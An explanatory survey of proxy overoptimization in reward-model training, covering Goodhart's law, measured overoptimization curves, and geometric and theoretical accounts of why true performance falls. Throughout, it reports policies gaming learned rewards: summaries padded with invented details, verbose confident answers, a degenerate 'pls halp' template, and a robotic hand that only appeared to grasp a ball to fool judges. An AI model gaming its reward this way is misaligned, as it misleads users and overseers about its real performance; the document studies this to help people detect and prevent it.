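# Detecting the onset of proxy overoptimization and stopping in time

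## What is proxy overoptimization, and what would it mean to stop in time?

Proxy overoptimization means optimizing a measurable score past the point where further gains in the score worsen performance on the real goal. It occurs in economic policy, in schools and in machine learning, where the score often comes from a trained model. Performance on the real goal tends to rise at first, because people choose scores that track what they care about. Later it can level off and fall while the score keeps climbing. Stopping in time would mean stopping when performance on the real goal peaks. People may not be able to see that peak, because they use a score when the real goal is expensive or impossible to measure.

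### A summarizer and its score

Readers of a two-sentence summary of a forum post want it to be accurate and give the main point. That is the true objective, but no program computes it. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* therefore collected human comparisons of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary in a pair people would prefer. The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a number, such as 1.4 for one summary and 0.9 for another. That number is the proxy, the measurable stand-in for the true objective.

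The program that writes the summaries follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For example, it might give one summary of a post a probability of one in a thousand. There are two common ways to get summaries with higher scores. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many steps. In each step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Best-of-n uses the same policy without changing it, generates n summaries (16, for example), and keeps the one with the highest score.

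Researchers often track how far either method has moved the outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a summarizer used to write a particular summary one time in a hundred and training made it write that summary every time, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and about 5.9 for a thousand. The divergence measures how far the model has moved, but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, since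 reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n does.

Suppose that the people who compared summaries tended to prefer ones with specific details, such as a name or a sum of money, over vague ones. The reward model learns this pattern, which the data support. Early in training, the policy starts to include details from the post, and readers like the summaries better. Once it has gained most of the score available from accurate details, it raises the score further by cramming in minor details until the main point gets lost, and later by adding details that the post does not contain. The score rises throughout, but readers' opinion of the summaries peaks partway through, and any training after that peak is overoptimization.

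The example is invented, but its elements are common. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and models that repeat rare word fragments because a quirk of the reward model favors them. Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall in experiments where a larger reward model replaced the human judges.

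Declining to optimize would be a poor answer, because the gains on the rising part of the curve can be large. In the real summarization project, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion trained only to imitate written examples. OpenAI's labelers even preferred its summaries to the ones the posts' authors had written.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

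The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem earlier, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce such a collapse. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for the noise that separates the score from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model trained on summaries with two or three details has no data on summaries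 with fifteen. In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks the link that made the measure informative, as when a teacher alters the grades. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

These mechanisms do not all produce a peak. The law's popular wording covers both a mild outcome, in which the score increasingly overstates the goal while the goal keeps improving, and a harsh one, in which the goal gets worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls these the weak and strong forms and studies them in a very simple model, where the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, so that very large errors are extremely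 rare, only the weak form occurs. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Gao and colleagues similarly reason that normally distributed noise alone would have let true performance keep rising with the proxy. The fall they observed therefore requires a different sort of noise or a different mechanism, and they attribute it mostly to the extremal mechanism.

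In the strict sense, overoptimization means the harsh outcome. Stopping early when only the mild outcome would occur gives up real improvement for no benefit.

### Why a validation set does not catch it

Overfitting in statistical models produces a similar curve, in which accuracy on the training examples keeps improving while accuracy on held-out examples gets worse. Lambert points out that both numbers measure the same task on different data. The routine remedy is to set some data aside, track the score on it, and stop training when that score starts to get worse.

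Early stopping on held-out data guards against overfitting but fails against overoptimization, because the policy really has become better at earning the proxy score. The reward model may well give an overtrained summarizer higher scores even on posts it has never seen. In that case the held-out score doesn't get worse, and the stopping rule never triggers. Detecting overoptimization requires a judge other than the reward model used in training. When OpenAI's researchers evaluated their summarizers on posts from the validation set, they also asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries.

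Proxy overoptimization overlaps with overfitting. Both Gao and colleagues and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on data outside that sample. A reward model can also overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and held-out data can reveal this. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. But this check can miss errors that both reward models share. If the raters overrate confident prose, both halves of the data will contain that bias, and both models can learn it.

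### Two meanings of "onset"

The onset of overoptimization can mean either of two moments. One is the peak, the amount of optimization at which true performance is highest. The other is exploitation onset, the first training step at which a recognizable exploit of the proxy becomes common. *SimHack* (2026) sets the threshold for "common" at half of sampled outputs, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sets it at a quarter. Counting exploits requires knowing which behaviors to count, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to the reward. This makes it possible to identify the step at which the policy begins to exploit them.

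A little arithmetic shows why the two moments can lie far apart. Let q(t) be the average quality that the summaries would have at step t without the exploit, h(t) the share of summaries that contain it, and c the quality that each such summary loses. True performance is then

$$q(t) - c\,h(t),$$

which rises as long as q grows faster than c·h. The peak therefore depends on rates of change, while exploitation onset depends on the level that h has reached. Say that summaries are otherwise improving by one point per hundred steps, and that an invented detail costs twenty points. True performance starts to fall once the share of summaries with invented details grows by more than five percentage points per hundred steps. That can happen while only one summary in twenty has any.

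Exploitation can also begin before quality peaks. A harmless stock phrase that pleases the reward model might spread to every summary while the summaries keep getting better. Quality may also decline through many small changes that nobody would call an exploit, in which case there is a peak but no onset of exploitation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction, defining reward gaming as any unintended way of increasing reward and treating the rise and later fall in quality as one particular form of it. An alarm built to catch an exploit may therefore go off too late or too early for someone who wants to stop at the peak.

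### What bounding the task does

Summarizing one post is a small job, and one might hope that this offers some protection. The best-developed case for small jobs is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each built to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where text goes in, text comes out, and the episode ends. Drexler argues that strong optimization can make such a service safer if the objective is limited in space, time and scope and also penalizes resource use and side effects. More optimization then removes abilities the task does not need, much as optimizing a car for racing removes room for passengers.

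On this view, a bounded task has limits on its scope, time and resources. Best-of-n should also limit how many candidates the program considers, because that number determines how strongly it optimizes the proxy.

A limit on scope restricts what the outputs can be about and what they can affect, but not how thoroughly the optimizer searches among the outputs that remain. A summary of fifty tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10²³⁵ forms, nearly all of them gibberish. The program may evaluate four candidates for the same post or 60,000, the number that Gao and colleagues reached in one experiment. With reinforcement learning, each summary is a short episode, but the training run contains as many episodes as the developer will pay for. Drexler separates the development of a service from its use and expects development to consume far more resources than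 a typical use. Much of the optimization pressure on the proxy comes during development, before the bounded service handles any requests.

His argument also concerns a different kind of harm, the kind a system might do outside its task. The summarizer that invents details fails at the task itself because the score for summarizing is wrong, and a penalty for side effects would not fix the score.

Bounding still limits the damage that one bad output can do. A reward model for a narrow range of inputs may also be easier to get right with the same number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data reduced overoptimization, which is consistent with this, though they did not vary the breadth of the task. Limits on time, computing power and candidates directly cap the optimization pressure, but a cap chosen to fit a budget could take effect well before the peak or long after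 it.

### Who is deciding, and what they can measure

For best-of-n, stopping in time means choosing a moderate n. Training allows more room for error because developers save checkpoints, copies of the policy at intervals. They can train past the peak and go back, provided they can tell afterwards which checkpoint was best. Going back may also be unnecessary, since true reward does not always fall. In the small simulated environments of Karwowski and colleagues, it typically either rose throughout or rose and then fell. How hard it is to tell these cases apart depends on whether the person deciding can measure all of the true objective, some of it occasionally, or none of it.

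Full measurement of the true objective is mostly limited to experiments, because anyone who could score every output on it for free would not need a proxy. Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective, used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Since the large model could score any output at any stage, they could see on a graph where its score peaked.

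Occasional measurement is more realistic. A developer pays people to judge samples from a few checkpoints and has to infer the rest of the curve. Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge because accurate estimates take many human labels, especially when the differences are small. Human judges can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. When judges are fooled, their ratings can keep rising after the performance people actually want has peaked.

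In the last position, the decider has no measurement of the true objective, perhaps because the results take years to show or because the work is too difficult for anyone available to check. They have only the proxy, the policy and whatever they are willing to assume about how wrong the proxy might be. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since a steadily rising proxy score is equally compatible with a true objective that is still improving and with one that began to fall long ago. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for this setting, where the environment's true reward is unknown.

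## What do the measured curves look like?

The standard curves come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their models were small by current standards, but later researchers have mostly kept their set-up, axes and formulas.

### The experiments of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues first trained GPT-3 language models to imitate human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. In each pair of answers, the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies because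 human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold score so that one unit equals one standard deviation.

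Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, leveled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gold scores on individual prompts were far more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates it was a sentence about a tornado, at −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, at 0.55. The smooth rise and fall appears only in the average, so someone who checks a handful of prompts may not see it.

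### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance (a change twice as large produces about four times the divergence), so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. By trying out different formulas, they found one that fit each method:

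$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

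| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that expression gives the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives about 147 candidates. The gold score there is 1, one standard deviation above the start. The curve is broad near its peak, so the score would still be about 0.94 with 25 or 1,400 candidates. It would be about 0.66 with 60,000 and would return to its starting value with about 24 million.

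Neither formula comes from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues think it is probably wrong near that point. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using runs of up to 1,000 candidates and it then also fit a run with 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores a developer normally sees.

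### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, so the differences between the curves came from β. The peak is sensitive to β. With α fixed at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data.

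*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models to measure how the peak gold score under best-of-n changes with M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew in line with the square root of ln M, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A plain logarithm fit the results for the smallest proxy almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The experiments stopped at 8,192 candidates, so if a curve was still rising there, its last point counted as its peak.

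Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy could plausibly exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. With only two policy sizes, the result is suggestive at best.

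Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and replace the reward model several times. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k. The peak then lies k times as far out and k times as high. Gao and colleagues offered this as a calculation and expected it to break down for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the repeated procedure with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to plateau after three rounds.

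### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

KL divergence gives clean curves for a single method, but the same number of nats can mean very different amounts of optimization in different methods. Best-of-n picks among outputs of the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Both the rise and the fall therefore happened at much larger divergences than with best-of-n.

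Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the starting policy. Their two final PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-n would need more than three million candidates to reach 14.

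The underlying problem is that divergence counts every change, whether or not it affects quality. If a policy starts opening every summary with a phrase it used to write one time in a thousand, its divergence rises by 6.9 nats, even if the phrase affects neither readers' judgments nor the reward model's scores. That is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces. A harmful change can add very little divergence; for example, raising the share of summaries with an invented detail from one in a thousand to one in fifty adds about 0.04 nats.

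Policies at the same divergence can also differ in how much they improve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) compares a policy trained on preference pairs with an idealized reweighting of the same candidate answers that gains the most proxy score for a given divergence. At the same divergence, the trained policy improved only about half as much as the reweighting, as measured by a separate reward model.

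The proxy score can also serve as the measure of pressure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the curves against it, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. *RePO* (2025) drops the starting policy from training, so there is no divergence to compute. It instead fits a curve of the same form against the average margin between preferred and rejected answers.

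### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. For each pair, they raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), and IPO and SLiC use different loss functions. In these methods, the change in an answer's log probability acts as an implicit reward, which can be wrong just as a reward model's score can.

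Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used all three methods, each with seven settings for how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. In place of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

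All three methods produced hump-shaped curves. With looser settings, the largest models usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any comparison twice, so repetition cannot explain it. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately. Policy size had only a weak effect in the Gao experiments, but here the policy also supplies the implicit reward. A smaller policy therefore means a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models did worse in both studies.

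The Gao formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which of these two formulas describes it better, and the formulas imply different declines after the peak.

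The usual training statistics gave no useful warning. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between win rates and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred answer. The hump remained after they corrected for the models' tendency to write longer answers.

### Curves rated by people

Curves based on human ratings are rare and have few points. Stiennon and colleagues produced an early one by training a series of policies against the same reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the starting policy. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

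The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries followed one template whatever the post was about, in which someone "stubbornly" did something, with "???" in the middle and "pls halp" at the end. Although the policy was badly overoptimized, its summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidates. One of their proxies was ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of their reward models.

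*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human preferences with simulated ones. When the researchers trained reward models on human preferences and optimized harder against them, with PPO or by choosing from more candidates, win rates rose and then fell. With plain GPT-4 preferences, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human data. When the researchers made their simulated annotators more variable, win rates again rose and then fell. They suspect that people's inconsistency, with each other and with themselves, makes the reward model worse and so contributes to overoptimization. Inconsistent labels cannot be the only cause, because the gold model of Gao and colleagues was perfectly consistent and the score still fell.

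Choi and colleagues worked at the other end of the curve, with very gentle optimization. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and gradually gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. For small amounts of optimization they proved that the gain in human ratings is approximately

$$A\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This is the Gao formula for best-of-n with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. When B is negative, it measures how quickly the gains slow down.

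Estimates from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than A alone did. But Choi and colleagues checked the formula only up to 0.10 nats, less than the roughly 0.19 nats reached by choosing the better of two candidates. Their curves end long before any peak, and they warn against using a negative B to predict a later fall.

### Newer models, and runs without a fall

Gold scores still rise and then fall in current models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family to write stories. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, some after writing out their reasoning. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters trained against a reasoning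 judge of the same size peaked at 803 points and ended at 501 after 460 steps. By then, a policy whose judge was the same model without any special training stood at 542, so the better proxy had led to the worse result by that point.

Raychev and colleagues also found that the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered directly did, as measured on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet the judges that answered directly produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how high the curve will peak.

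True performance does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a drop of only 14 questions, but a larger test supports it. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was just 0.007. If that was an average per token, which some training software logs, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, an alarm set to a few nats on that log would not have gone off.

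In other runs, the gold score fell little or not at all. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that discourages outputs unlike those the reward model saw in training. With this method, gold and proxy scores rose together for all three proxy sizes, while most of the competing methods overoptimized. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, describes four possible curve shapes for methods that select among candidates: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Its simplest example of a harmless error is a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct, so best-of-n does no damage.

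Lambert, by contrast, calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when training on human feedback, because a learned reward is always an approximation. The runs without a fall are consistent with his claim, since any of them might have peaked with more training, but they show that a developer can finish a realistic run without reaching the peak.

### What a gold reward model can show about human judgment

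With a gold reward model, researchers can show that a proxy trained on a judge's own choices can make a policy worse by that judge's standards. They can also afford to compare proxies, methods and amounts of data. The human-rated curves from Stiennon and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* have the same general shape, so the hump is not just an artifact of using a model as the judge.

The location of the peak is much less likely to carry over to people, because the gold model makes mistakes. On the riddle about holes and water, it scored the sentence about potholes slightly higher than the right answer, "A sponge", so a policy that moved from sponges to potholes would count as improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves capture only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gap between the gold model and what people want can cause overoptimization of its own, which the curves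 don't show.

Errors shared by the gold model and the proxies are likely to make the peak look later than it is. Gao and colleagues built both on GPT-3, and they warn that correlation between reward models could limit how well the results transfer. If both models overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising as answers grow longer, even after human readers start to find them too long.

Accuracy on ordinary outputs does not show that a gold judge is reliable along the whole curve. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues matched 79% of the preferences inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories. They point out that this does not establish agreement with people on the stories that a heavily optimized policy writes, which may look very different. Those stories determine where the curve turns down, and they may be as far from the gold judge's training data as from the proxy's.

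Aouad and colleagues made gold labels more lifelike in some experiments by adding noise, which changed about a third of the labels. The relationship between data and peak score kept roughly the same form. But random noise imitates only people's inconsistency, not a bias that most raters share, such as a taste for confident prose. To detect a shared bias, researchers need better-informed judges or a check against the facts, applied to outputs from before and after the supposed peak.

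## Why does true performance turn down during training?

Karwowski and colleagues attribute the downturn to limits on what a policy can do. They studied small environments with finitely many states and actions, where training can be described as a path through a geometric shape. At first, the policy can move straight toward a higher proxy score. Once the probability of some action reaches zero, the policy has to change direction to keep raising the score, and the new direction may reduce true performance.

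### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The occupancy measure of a policy π lists the discounted frequency with which it takes each action a in each state s:

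$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

With 100 states and 5 actions, this is a list of 500 numbers, which makes each policy a point in a 500-dimensional space. A reward function R is also a list of 500 numbers, one for each action in each state. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up the products gives the policy's expected return:

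$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R$$

Because this is a dot product, the return depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of R.

The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. On each of its faces, the frequency of some action in some state is zero. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the polytope in this example has 400 dimensions rather than 500.

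The proxy and the true reward each point in a direction through this shape. Karwowski and colleagues remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then measure the angle between the remainders. At zero degrees the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180 degrees they rank them in opposite orders.

They model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it can only follow the part of the proxy's direction that lies along that face, which may point away from the true reward and so lower the true return.

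### A worked example

Suppose a summarizer receives two equally common types of request and either includes an extra detail or leaves it out. It includes the detail with probability p for the first type and q for the second, so the possible policies form a square with p and q each running from 0 to 1. The detail helps readers who make the first type of request but obscures the main point for those who make the second, while the proxy rewards it in both cases. Apart from a constant factor, the proxy return is 2p + q and the true return is 2p − q, and the angle between their gradients is about 53 degrees.

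From (0.5, 0.5), steepest ascent raises p twice as fast as q and reaches the edge of the square at (1, 0.75). Only q can still rise, so the path turns and runs along the edge to (1, 1).

| | Start (0.5, 0.5) | Edge (1, 0.75) | Corner (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 2p + q | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| True reward, 2p − q | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| A different true reward, 0.4p + 2.2q | 1.3 | 2.05 | 2.6 |

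The summaries of the second type get worse from the first step. Improvements in the first type outweigh this harm until p reaches 1, after which only the harm remains.

Stopping at the edge would give a true reward of 1.25. The best policy, at (1, 0), scores 2, but the path never goes near it. Early stopping can only pick the best point on the path that the proxy has determined.

The last row uses a different true reward, which also lies 53 degrees from the proxy but on the other side. This reward rises all the way to the corner. A developer who saw only the proxy would see the same path and scores in both cases. They could see the turn at the edge without measuring the true objective, but the turn doesn't show whether true performance is about to fall.

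### Why each further boundary adds risk

True reward can fall only when α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, where α is the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the interior of the square, α is zero, so true reward can't fall if θ is below 90 degrees. On the edge, α is about 63 degrees, so true reward is certain to keep rising only if θ is less than about 27 degrees.

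Karwowski and colleagues prove that α never shrinks along a path of steepest ascent. Suppose a later stretch gained more proxy reward per unit of distance than an earlier one. Then a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also have gained more per unit of distance than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, it contains that line, so steepest ascent would have followed it instead. As training continues, the range of true rewards that are certain to keep rising can therefore narrow but not widen. Their stopping rule relies on this result.

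Later stretches of the path can still raise true reward, even though the risk of harm is greater. Suppose we add a third type of request, with probability r of including the detail, and let the proxy be 3p + 2q + r and the true reward p − q + r. From the center of the cube, the path first hits the limit on p, then the limit on q, and ends at the corner (1, 1, 1). The angle α is zero on the first stretch, 53 degrees on the second and 74 degrees on the third. True reward rises from 0.5 to 0.83, falls to 0.75 and then climbs to 1.0. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the highest true reward on the path, which comes at the end.

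### How often a fall occurs

To estimate how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues optimized many proxies in simulated environments, including square grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each environment they drew two random reward functions and treated the first as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly correct to independent of the true reward.

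In this study, they computed policies at 27 levels of optimization pressure using two methods, neither of which was steepest ascent. One method gives the policy a bonus for randomness and gradually withdraws it. The other assigns higher probabilities to actions with higher long-term value, and favors them more strongly as the pressure rises.

They measured a drop as the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, with returns scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its text treats drops as positive.) Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop.

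That percentage depends heavily on how the researchers built the proxies. More proxies close to the true reward would have lowered it. In several of the environments, the sampling also made the reward positive in terminal states and negative or zero everywhere else, so even two independently drawn rewards both favored reaching a terminal state. Real proxies are not random blends, so there is no reason to expect true performance to fall in one of every five real training runs. The study does show that true performance can fall without a specially constructed environment.

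In follow-up experiments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time. Larger angles went with larger drops, as expected from the geometry, but the correlation was only 0.29, which means the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation. True performance also tended to peak later when the angle was smaller (correlation −0.34). The number of states had no significant effect. They describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant, but its correlation with the size of the drop was only −0.06. The weak correlation with the angle makes sense given the square, where two true rewards at the same angle led to opposite outcomes.

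### Proxies that leave something out

True performance can also fall because the proxy ignores part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and a robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy covers only ad revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention.

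Suppose the two attributes in the proxy start at 1 each and the two omitted ones at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. Shifting resources toward the proxy first raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Shifting more lowers it, and when the omitted attributes reach zero, utility is about 14, below where it started.

This curve turns for a different reason than the path in the square does. The boundary is curved, so each further gain in revenue and engagement quality requires giving up more diversity and well-being than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource. Moving resources to the attributes in the proxy raises utility while their sensitivity is higher than that of the omitted attributes, and lowers utility once it is lower. Utility peaks where the two sensitivities are equal, but the proxy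 score doesn't show where that is.

Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The second gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. The conditions are that extreme changes to the world are always either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. To prove this, they take the state with the best proxy score among those with acceptable utility. Giving up a little more of an omitted attribute always improves the proxy score, so the proxy's optimum must lie outside the acceptable states.

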